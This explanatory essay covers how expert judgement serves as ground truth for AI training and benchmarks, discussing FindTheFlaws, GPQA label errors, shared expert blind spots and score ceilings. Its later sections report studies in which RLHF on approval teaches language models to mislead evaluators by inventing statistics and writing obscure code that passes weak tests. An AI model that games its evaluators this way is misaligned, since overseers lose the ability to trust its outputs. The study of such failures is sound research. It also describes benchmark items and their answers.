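# Domain experts as the gold standard for AI outputs at the limit of human expertise

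## What it means to treat expert judgement as the truth

In AI research, a gold standard is the set of judgements that researchers treat as true when they score other judgements or a model's outputs. For simple tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a dog, nearly anyone can supply these judgements. For harder tasks, developers turn to domain experts, who have advanced training and actively work in the task's field. A non-expert here means someone who works outside that field, though they may be highly skilled. Expert judgement is hardest to rely on at the frontier of difficulty, the range of tasks on which even qualified experts often fail, disagree or need hours to decide.

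One question in MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions, describes a 37-year-old woman with blood clots in her leg and lung whose doctors send her home on a long-term anticoagulant. Two months later, two measures of her clotting speed, the prothrombin time and the partial thromboplastin time, are 23 and 20 seconds. The task is to name the first clotting factor in the pathway that her treatment targets. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote several fluent paragraphs on anticoagulants and chose factor X, because some widely used drugs block it directly. A lay reader could not fault this answer. A clinician rejected it, reasoning that only the prothrombin time is high, so the drug must be acting on the extrinsic pathway, which begins with factor VII. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's answer as flawed and gives the clinician's comment as the explanation.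 An AI system later tested on this item gains a mark for calling the answer flawed and loses one for calling it correct.

### Labels in training and in testing

Developers use human judgements, or labels, both to train models and to test them. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs of a language model. Second, if several annotators ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, a separate model that scores any possible output. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

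The reward model is therefore an estimate of approval. If annotators regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, it earns a high score, and the last step makes it more common. The model learns to give answers that its evaluators approve of, whether or not they are right. A preference label records only which of the available answers the annotator thought was better, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that sometimes all of them are wrong. Lambert also warns that annotators' biases pass easily into the final model.

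Coyne distinguishes labels that extend the designers' own preferences, labels that carry the authority of a representative public, and labels that serve as evidence. When the question is whether an output is true, the label is evidence. Developers then have reason to hire specialists for what they know, but the label can also be false.

In testing, the labels serve as an answer key, and a model's score is the share of items on which its output matches the key. Suppose that ten answers in a key of a hundred are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while a model that matches the key throughout, including the ten mistakes, scores 100%. The score measures only agreement with the key, so somebody has to recheck the items to find the mistakes.

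*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test of contract-review software in which wrong labels were treated as the truth. A program turned annotators' feedback into labels by searching for a particular piece of text, and entered "compliant" by default when the text was missing. One contract labelled this way lacked mandatory tax clauses. The AI agent under test noticed the omission, but the scoring system used the wrong label and counted the correct answer as a false alarm. Another test item required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. This error proved useful because an agent that read the contract honestly could not pass the item, so a perfect score became a sign that something was wrong.

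Label errors also matter more as models improve, because mislabeled items account for a larger share of a model's recorded errors when it makes few real mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits image-recognition tests and finds that roughly a third to a half of the errors charged to the five most accurate models were on images whose label was wrong or in doubt, depending on how the audit judged the labels.

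### FindTheFlaws

FindTheFlaws is a good example of expert labels being treated as the truth, partly because its makers took more care than most. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and pair difficult questions with long solutions that experts have marked as correct or flawed. Researchers use it to study whether a weak judge, human or machine, can catch a stronger system's errors.

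The flaws in the medical set that contains the clotting question are GPT-4's own mistakes. In the science set, GPT-4 drafted deceptive arguments for wrong answers, and specialists reworked most of the drafts to make the errors subtler. Of the 20 specialists, 17 held a relevant PhD. The specialists were told to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and check the calculations.

For each of the 319 medical questions, two clinicians gave their own answer and assessed GPT-4's without seeing the answer key. They could look things up and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Even so, individual clinicians matched the key only 51% to 59% of the time, and the two assigned to a question chose the same answer in 60.8% of cases. On 97 questions, neither matched the key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether both clinicians had erred, the key was wrong, or doctors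 trained largely in Britain were applying different standards from an American examination's. They marked the 97 as unreliable and scored models on the other 222. In the surgical set, two reviewers read AI-written arguments sentence by sentence, and Recchia and colleagues were similarly strict, excluding from the scores the fifth of sentences that only one reviewer objected to.

This filtering removes items on which the experts visibly disagree. It leaves in place any item on which they made the same mistake.

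The resulting scores are hard to interpret. For the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured judges by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that rewards accepting correct solutions and penalises accepting flawed ones. On the medical set, the best model scored 0.937. The baseline, from clinicians who each judged alone, was 0.548. Those clinicians approved about 56% of the answers that the dataset lists as flawed. If the labels are right, these were false acceptances, meaning approvals of wrong outputs. The model may have scored higher because it judges clinical questions better, because it better reproduces the conventions of an American examination, or both. Every item counted has the support of both the answer key and at least one clinician, so the first explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, but the F1 scores would be the same under either.

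### Random errors, shared errors and agreement

The usual remedy for an unreliable evaluator is to hire several. This reduces random errors, which evaluators make independently of one another. But evaluators of the same kind can also make the same mistake together. Adding more of them does not reduce these shared errors, and their agreement hides them. Shared errors often come from a blind spot, a kind of error that an evaluator or group regularly fails to notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) documents a blind spot among ordinary annotators, who give too little weight to factual errors in their overall ratings and prefer text with an assertive tone.

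If three evaluators each miss 20% of the flaws in a set of solutions and the majority decides, the panel misses a flaw when at least two of them miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of exactly two misses is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 and the probability of three is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the panel misses 10.4% of the flaws, just over half the rate of a single evaluator. If the three always miss the same flaws, the panel misses 20%, the same as one evaluator.

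Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose that all three evaluators share a blind spot covering 10% of flaws, and that each independently misses one in nine of the rest, so that each misses 20% overall. The majority then misses 13.1%.

| How the misses arise | Each evaluator misses | Majority of three misses | All three agree | A very large panel misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 10.4% | on 52% of flaws | close to 0% |
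| Half from a common blind spot | 20% | 13.1% | on 73% of flaws | close to 10% |
| Entirely shared | 20% | 20% | on 100% of flaws | 20% |

Agreement rises down the table while accuracy falls. Someone who saw only the votes would most trust the panel with perfect agreement, which is the least accurate of the three. Agreement measures reliability, or how likely another evaluator of the same kind is to give the same verdict, but it does not measure whether that verdict is true. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, also notes that annotators who all agree may all be mistaken.

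Agreement among experts can be good evidence that they are right. If evaluators reach their verdicts separately and each is right more often than not, their agreement is hard to explain unless they are tracking something real. Condorcet's jury theorem expresses this argument mathematically, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a family of results in which many people together outperform one, "in suitable circumstances". For experts, the most doubtful of these circumstances is independence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* observes that members of many expert panels, like jurors in a courtroom, all respond to a single body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads everyone, and enlarging the panel cannot help. Three specialists who rely on the same faulty textbook have this problem even if they never speak to one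 another.

AI evaluators can make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

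### When expert intuition deserves trust

Psychologists largely agree on when experience produces skill. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what an expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

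A nurse in a neonatal unit meets both conditions. Infants who are about to fall seriously ill show early signs, and the nurse soon finds out which ones did. A stock picker fails the first condition, because any public sign that a stock will rise would already be reflected in its price. Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their job but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much less good at noticing fraud. Experts may not know which tasks they are less skilled at, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

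The hardest problems often arise in highly regular fields, such as mathematics and chemistry, but feedback on them tends to be missing. A specialist who assesses a new proof or an unfamiliar diagnosis may wait years to learn whether the verdict was right, or may never find out. Each problem at this level is also somewhat new, so practice on earlier ones carries over only in part. Paid annotation can make matters worse, because if the expert's verdict becomes the answer key, only another expert's opinion can correct it. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, and whose predictions seemed to be confirmed because the physician's unwashed hands gave patients the disease.

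Their conditions concern intuition, but experts who evaluate AI outputs also calculate, look things up and reread. Slow checking can succeed where intuition has had no training. Experts still rely on intuition to choose what to check, since nobody re-derives every line, and they may pass over a step that looks routine to them. The problem is more serious when even the experts are unsure which answer is right. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that if the correct answers are uncertain enough, scoring against a single key may show no difference between an expert and someone who labels at random.

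### Two hypotheses

What follows for expert labels depends on which of two hypotheses is nearer the truth.

The removal hypothesis holds that training in a field removes blind spots. Experts learn to notice the kinds of error that non-experts regularly miss, and the mistakes experts still make are mostly random. If the hypothesis is right, a large enough panel of experts would come close to the truth, and the problem at the limit of human expertise would be the cost of the panel.

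The replacement hypothesis is that training removes some of a non-expert's systematic errors but introduces new ones, which people with the same training share. A panel of experts could then be unanimous and wrong, and hiring more of them would only make the mistake look better supported.

The clotting question supports the hypothesis that expertise removes errors, since the clinician used a cue that means nothing to a lay reader. The British-trained doctors who faced an American examination show how expertise could instead replace some errors with others, because shared training can lead a whole panel to make the same errors. Average accuracy can't distinguish these hypotheses, since both would be consistent with experts missing 20% of flaws and non-experts missing 50%. The hypotheses differ on whether the experts' misses are scattered across items or concentrated on certain kinds of flaw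 that one expert after another overlooks.

To test an expert's verdict, researchers need some other way of knowing the truth. One way is to insert errors on purpose and check whether an evaluator misses them. These planted errors allow exact counts and a fair comparison between experts and non-experts. However, they may differ from the errors that AI systems make unprompted, as Recchia and colleagues concede about their own, and nobody can plant a kind of error that the whole field fails to recognise.

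Expert verdicts that were later overturned provide examples of naturally occurring errors, such as a proof that referees accepted before someone found a flaw in it. However, these examples include only the mistakes that someone eventually found, and the mistakes most widely shared among experts are the least likely to be found.

The remaining source is the outside check, a test of correctness that does not depend on expert opinion, such as a computer program that verifies a proof, an experiment, or a forecast whose outcome is now known. An outside check can expose an error that every expert in a field would make. Many questions have no such check, and where one exists, a person must still judge whether the formal statement or the experiment matches the question the expert was asked.

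## Experts and novices given the same misleading material

A study can compare the removal and replacement hypotheses by showing experts and novices the same misleading material and recording who is misled. If only the novices are, training in the field probably removes that error. If only the experts are, training may have introduced it. Often both groups are misled, which neither hypothesis allows for. In that case expertise neither caused nor removed the error, and a panel of experts would still share it.

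### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations

The best evidence that expertise can remove a blind spot comes from Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding. Each explanation also came in a version with an extra sentence about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which explained nothing. Readers rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to 3.

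The readers were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. Taking a class in the subject was apparently not enough to remove the effect.

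In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. The extra sentence again raised ratings among people with little expertise, and its effect shrank as expertise grew. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. But the effect depends on the material. When Väth and colleagues gave one of the 18 items to 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates over 14 years, the students rated the good explanation higher without the neuroscience.

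In the online study, experts were not detectably better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts with years in academia gave two or three points to a mere restatement. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or a post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. In an earlier experiment that Väth and colleagues cite, experts rated good explanations much higher than bad ones, at 1.53 and −0.66. Still, ignoring a superfluous sentence and noticing that an explanation is empty seem to be different skills.

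An equation can have the same effect as a brain scan. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract described food sharing among foragers and the other the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a final sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The added sentence made no sense in either abstract.

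Among the 84 participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, the equation raised an abstract's rating by 6.6 points on average. Among the 31 with degrees in other fields such as education, the gain was 13.9 points. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract 1.3 points lower with the equation, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the social scientists were closer to their subject than the mathematicians. Knowing mathematics, the field that the nonsense came from, seems to have protected people. General research experience did not help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. An AI-written report that mixes sociology with statistics may therefore need an expert in each. The experiment is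 only suggestive about specialists, because Eriksson recruited the participants online for 50 cents each, 88% of them held a master's degree rather than a doctorate, and something other than mathematical training may explain the difference between the groups.

### Claiming to know invented terms

Some errors grow with people's confidence in their own expertise. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how much they knew about personal finance and whether they knew particular financial terms, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The error was also specific to the field. People who thought they knew a lot about biology tended to claim knowledge of invented biological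 terms.

People with a lower opinion of their own knowledge claimed to recognise invented terms less often, so novices are not equally prone to this error. But the cause was self-perceived expertise, and the participants were not specialists. The result matters most for how developers recruit evaluators, because asking annotators to declare their own expertise may select people who will claim to recognise a term that a model has made up. It is less clear that a real specialist would do so, or that someone who claims to recognise an invented term would also approve an answer built on it.

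### A familiar solution in chess

Chess players are better subjects for this kind of research because their ratings measure their skill precisely. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. A famous sequence called smothered mate wins in five moves, and a less familiar one wins in three. Every player spotted the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All the Grand Masters found the three-move win, as did half of the International Masters and 18% of the Masters. None of the Candidate Masters found it, although they are about three standard deviations above the average rated player.

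Every player who missed the shorter win found it when the researchers moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one. To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the altered position to weaker players. Masters facing the original position did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who faced the altered one.

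Eye tracking suggests how the effect works. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes Candidate Masters who said they were looking for a shorter win while their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. They thought they were searching with an open mind. Strong players also underestimate how often their peers fail this way. Twelve experts who saw both solutions predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. If this holds in other fields, asking experts what their colleagues are likely to miss is a poor way to find blind spots.

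The effect also occurs in novices. Bilalić and colleagues showed the original position to several players weaker than Candidate Masters, and all of them missed the shorter win. Expertise therefore did not cause the failure, and players with enough of it avoided the failure entirely. In a later experiment, reported in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose a familiar move that was good but not the best.

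Sheridan and Reingold also used three positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too. The chess results are therefore limited evidence about how well experts judge AI outputs. In the other positions, the experts settled for a good solution and missed a better one, which is a less serious mistake than accepting a solution that fails. They could also test a tempting move by working out the replies, but many fields have no such quick test.

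A few older experiments come closer to showing that knowledge itself worsens performance. In one that Bilalić and colleagues review, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than others on a word-association test when the associations with baseball were misleading. In another, expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, though they still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were working outside their area of expertise. That objection is fair, but problems at the limit of human expertise can also look familiar while following different rules.

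### Gorillas in scans and fingerprints

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for suspicious nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into several of the images. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it. This is an example of inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because they are attending to something else. The radiologists still did better than novices given the same scans, none of whom saw the gorilla, as Robson and Tangen (2023) point out in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*.

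Other studies also find little difference between the groups. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The confidence interval ranged from a substantial benefit of expertise to a small disadvantage.

Robson and Tangen found one case in which experts did worse than novices. They asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. When the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, 6 of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed it. When it was large and blended into the ridges, resembling the effect of uneven pressure, only 2 of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices. The analysts spent about twice as long on that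 pair as the novices did.

Analysts learn to ignore differences in pressure because these don't indicate whose finger made the print. This habit is probably why they missed the gorilla. If so, expertise introduced the error, as the replacement hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is thin. The difference between analysts and novices in noticing the gorilla is not significant if one counts only people who mentioned it during the comparison, and the analysts were on average twice the novices' age. The habit also serves the analysts well. They judged 93% of pairs correctly, against 69% for novices, and never matched two prints from different sources. It would do harm only if something important looked like the variation they had learned to ignore.

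This can happen in medicine. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five radiology studies with unexpected objects, some clinically important, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another, much as the smothered mate kept chess players from finding the shorter win.

### What happens when a model trains on approval

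The psychologists' material stayed the same however people responded to it, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's outputs change according to what evaluators approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong outputs harder to catch. They used two small language models, now long out of date, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. Human evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after training.

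For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces. For the programming task, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues call these evaluators experts, but they are better described as capable people working under time pressure.

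The evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the models had hardly become more accurate.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
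| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

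The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, which revealed the error. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators could not follow the logic and had to rely on tests. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes they looked for first. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong but passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

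The design of the programming reward partly caused this result. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A reward that excludes hard cases will naturally produce programs that fail on them. But the reward was a realistic substitute for human evaluation. It correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

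As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct outputs. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it did after training on approval. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the models misleading.

They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on the model trained on approval. A judge that catches planted errors may likewise miss errors that training produces by accident.

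### Would expert approval select for errors that experts miss?

If training an AI on the approval of hurried evaluators produces errors that those evaluators miss, training it on the approval of experts might produce errors that experts miss.

1. Training makes a kind of output more common if evaluators, or a reward model that imitates them, tend to approve it.
2. Experts regularly approve certain kinds of wrong output.
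3. The model produces outputs of these kinds often enough for training to reinforce them.
4. On the tasks in question, the model reaches them more easily than it reaches correct outputs.

If all four are true, training on expert approval will raise the approval rate largely by making these errors more common.

The first premise describes how the method works. The second depends on the difference between random and shared errors. Suppose each expert misses 20% of wrong outputs at random. Over many labels, a wrong output of any kind gets an average approval of 0.2 and a correct one gets close to 1, so training still favours correct work. If every expert misses the same kind of error, outputs with that error also get close to 1, and the reward no longer distinguishes them from correct ones.

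A blind spot that experts share with novices supports the argument as well as one caused by expertise, so the chess and radiology results count in its favour even though they don't support the replacement hypothesis. Weisberg's result counts against the argument, because a model trained on neuroscientists' approval would gain nothing by adding irrelevant brain scans. Experts also answer hard science questions correctly far more often than skilled outsiders do, which leaves a model fewer errors to exploit.

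None of the psychology experiments shows experts regularly approving wrong answers in their own field. If the labels are right, the FindTheFlaws clinicians came closer, approving more than half of the answers listed as flawed. The Einstellung effect suggests how experts could come to approve wrong answers. An expert who reads a model's answer before working out their own already has a solution in mind, which can make it hard to see others, as the smothered mate showed. Radiologists, for instance, can be swayed by an AI system's wrong suggestion.

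The last two premises depend on how hard the task is. In an invented example, experts approve all correct outputs, 90% of errors in their blind spot and 5% of other errors. In each round of training, the developers keep only the approved outputs, and the model learns to produce the three kinds of output in the same proportions as they occur among those approved.

| | Correct | Blind-spot errors | Other errors | Experts approve |
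|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, before training | 2% | 10% | 88% | 15% |
| Hard task, after two rounds | 19% | 78% | 2% | 90% |
| Easier task, before training | 60% | 2% | 38% | 64% |
| Easier task, after two rounds | 97% | 3% | under 1% | over 99% |

On the easier task, expert approval works well as a training signal despite the blind spot. On the hard task, accuracy rises from 2% to 19%, but approval rises to 90% and most outputs are errors that experts usually miss. Because experts approve correct outputs slightly more often than these errors, correct outputs would eventually outnumber them, but not until the sixteenth round. If experts approved both equally often, the errors would always outnumber the correct outputs.

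The best objection to the argument is to its fourth premise, because an error that survives a careful expert may be harder to produce than a correct answer. A bad program can easily pass two simple tests, but it is hard to pass thirty varied ones without solving the problem. A specialist who checks every step of an argument is more like the thirty tests. But experts with limited time skip steps that look routine, and an error in one of those may be easy for the model to produce. Wen's control experiment is another reason for caution. Training on correctness improved accuracy, so the models could give better answers, but training on approval mostly failed to find them.

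If a kind of error that experts used to miss became common, they might also start to notice it and change their labels. But they would need to learn that their earlier verdicts were wrong, and such feedback is scarcest on the hardest tasks.

The argument is therefore most convincing where correct answers are rare and experts check only part of the work, and weakest where they can check all of it. Wen and colleagues did not test the argument on experts. They did not vary their evaluators' skill, which they list as a limitation.

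A direct test would use hard problems that have an outside check. Researchers would train copies of one model on non-experts' approval, on experts' approval and on the check, and then measure how many wrong outputs from each copy new experts accept. If the argument is right, they would accept more from the copy trained on expert approval than from the copy trained on the check. The expert labels would be slow to collect. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 judgements to train the reward model for their reading task. Collecting that many from experts would take about 4,100 hours at 29 minutes each, the time a clinician typically spent on a FindTheFlaws question.

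## GPQA: scientists answering one another's questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a science test in which experts checked other experts' questions. David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. "Google-proof" means that a capable person from another field should fail even with web access. AI developers mostly use a subset of 198 questions called Diamond.

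### How Rein and colleagues made the test

An expert wrote a question with an answer and an explanation. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the writer could then revise the question once. A third expert in the field answered the revised version. Three skilled non-experts, who could search the web, also tried to answer each question.

In an essay on NYU's website, Rein gives a rough breakdown of the work. Writing a question took about 30 minutes, each expert check took 15, and each non-expert attempt took 20, for a total of two hours per question once all the checks and attempts are counted. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the project cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes per question, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. Recruitment was also hard because people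 with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs already.

Diamond questions had to pass two filters. The first required both expert validators to choose the writer's answer, or one to choose it while the other made a clear mistake. The second required that at most one of the three non-experts get the question right, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models. This second filter selects for difficulty but doesn't catch a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, a non-expert who works out the true answer is marked wrong, which helps the question qualify.

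### What the gap between experts and non-experts proves

Across all the questions that Rein and colleagues collected, before any filtering, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a figure of 34% for the non-experts, which is only nine points above chance. Training in a field evidently gave the experts something that intelligence, effort and a search engine could not replace. This supports the removal hypothesis, at least for answering questions. GPQA's validators did not have to judge someone else's fluent answer, which is a different task.

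The gap between expert and non-expert accuracy is weaker evidence that the experts were right, because other experts wrote the answers they had to match. If everyone in a field had learned the same false rule, writers and validators would agree on the wrong answer, non-experts would miss it, and the gap would grow. The gap is even weaker evidence on Diamond, because the filters kept the questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong.

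### Rein's reading of the disagreements

Rein wrote the essay after people on Twitter criticised one of the physics questions. In it, he replied that many more questions probably contained mistakes. If validators disagreed with a question's writer 35% of the time, up to about a third of the questions could be wrong, ambiguous or without a correct answer.

Some of the disagreement came from validators' mistakes, since the questions are hard and two experts in the same subfield may know different things. Rein and colleagues read all the validators' responses and found that in 25% of the disagreements the validator described their own mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74%. The other 26 points are a mixture of bad questions and mistakes that no validator admitted, and the responses do not show how much of each.

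The slips that validators admitted look like random errors. But validators could admit a slip only after learning the intended answer, and some may have found it easier to blame themselves than to dispute the question. If that happened often, the 74% figure is too high.

Diamond should have a smaller share of flawed questions, because its questions passed two expert checks. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of them are sound, and guesses the true figure is near the top of that range. The uncertainty comes from validators who chose the writer's answer for a different or mistaken reason. The only way Rein could think of to measure how often this happened was to have writers and validators discuss each question.

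The filter works less well when experts share the same errors. As an invented example, suppose that 15% of the original questions have a wrong key and that each validator answers 70% of the sound questions correctly, so both match the key on 49% of sound questions. If each validator matches a wrong key only 10% of the time, both do so on 1% of bad questions, and fewer than one in 200 of the surviving questions has a wrong key. If the writers' mistakes are instead common misconceptions, which each validator repeats 60% of the time, both match the key on 36% of bad questions. More than 11% of the surviving questions then have a wrong key, only about a quarter less than the original 15%.

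The criticised question shows how an expert can reach the intended answer despite flaws in the wording and formulas. It concerned Kraus operators, which describe how a process such as noise changes a quantum state. The wording assigned the operators to the state itself, and one formula had a wrong coefficient. The first validator admitted a "careless mistake" in answering, then endorsed the intended answer and praised the question. The validator explained that a solver could find that answer by elimination, checking which options met the general conditions for Kraus operators. The second validator noticed the bad wording after the only round of revision had ended. A physicist who wrote to Rein after the release could still tell that the intended option was correct.

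A flawed question can still have a correct answer key. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab sort flawed questions into three groups: those with ambiguous wording, those with a wrong key and those that the scoring software grades incorrectly. On GPQA, only some flaws lower a correct model's score. In the Kraus question, for example, a model that got the physics right would still have picked the answer in the key.

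### The score ceiling

The score ceiling is the highest score that an always-correct model can get when part of the answer key is wrong.

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on the remaining sound questions, and *r* the share of bad questions on which the model repeats the key's mistake. Then:

- score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *r*
- true accuracy ≤ (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × (1 − *r*)

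We can calculate only an upper limit on true accuracy here, because a model that avoids the key's mistake may still choose another wrong option. A model that is always correct has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so its score is 1 − *e*.

Suppose 8% of the answers in the key are wrong. The table compares a model that is always correct with one that answers correctly on 96% of the questions where the key is right and repeats the key's mistake on 60% of those where it is wrong.

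| Out of 100 questions | Always-correct model | Model that often repeats the key's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the 92 sound questions | 92 | 88.3 |
| Points from the 8 bad questions | 0 | 4.8 |
| Score | 92% | 93.1% |
| True accuracy | 100% | at most 91.5% |

The less accurate model scores higher because it gains 4.8 points from the key's mistakes and loses only 3.7 through its own errors on sound questions. In general, an imperfect model beats an always-correct one whenever *e* × *r* is greater than (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*). As models improve, the second product shrinks, so a small tendency to repeat the key's mistakes can determine which model ranks higher.

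Rein suggests using the rate of expert agreement to estimate the ceiling. Gains above that ceiling would increasingly mean that a model had become better at predicting question writers' mistakes. Rein considers this skill useful, but it differs from answering science questions. Rein thinks that scores above 74% on Diamond still mostly measure scientific ability, because the filters removed most of the bad questions.

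A model can repeat a key's mistakes without having seen the key, since it may have learned the same misconception as the writer from the same textbooks. It may also have seen the key, because GPQA is public. Other tests show that *r* can vary widely between models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the label errors they detected in tests of preference judgements, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether it had trained on related data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the tests. Larger models can repeat a key's mistakes too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that on mislabelled items, smaller models tended to beat larger ones once the labels were corrected.

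One way to detect the problem is to correct the wrong labels and rescore the model. If it had been repeating the old labels, its score on those items should fall. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests of word meaning and concludes that the leading models' scores came from competence rather than memorised labels. For GPQA, a fall would show that a model shared the key's mistakes, but not whether it had memorised them or made them independently.

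### Audits of the remaining misses

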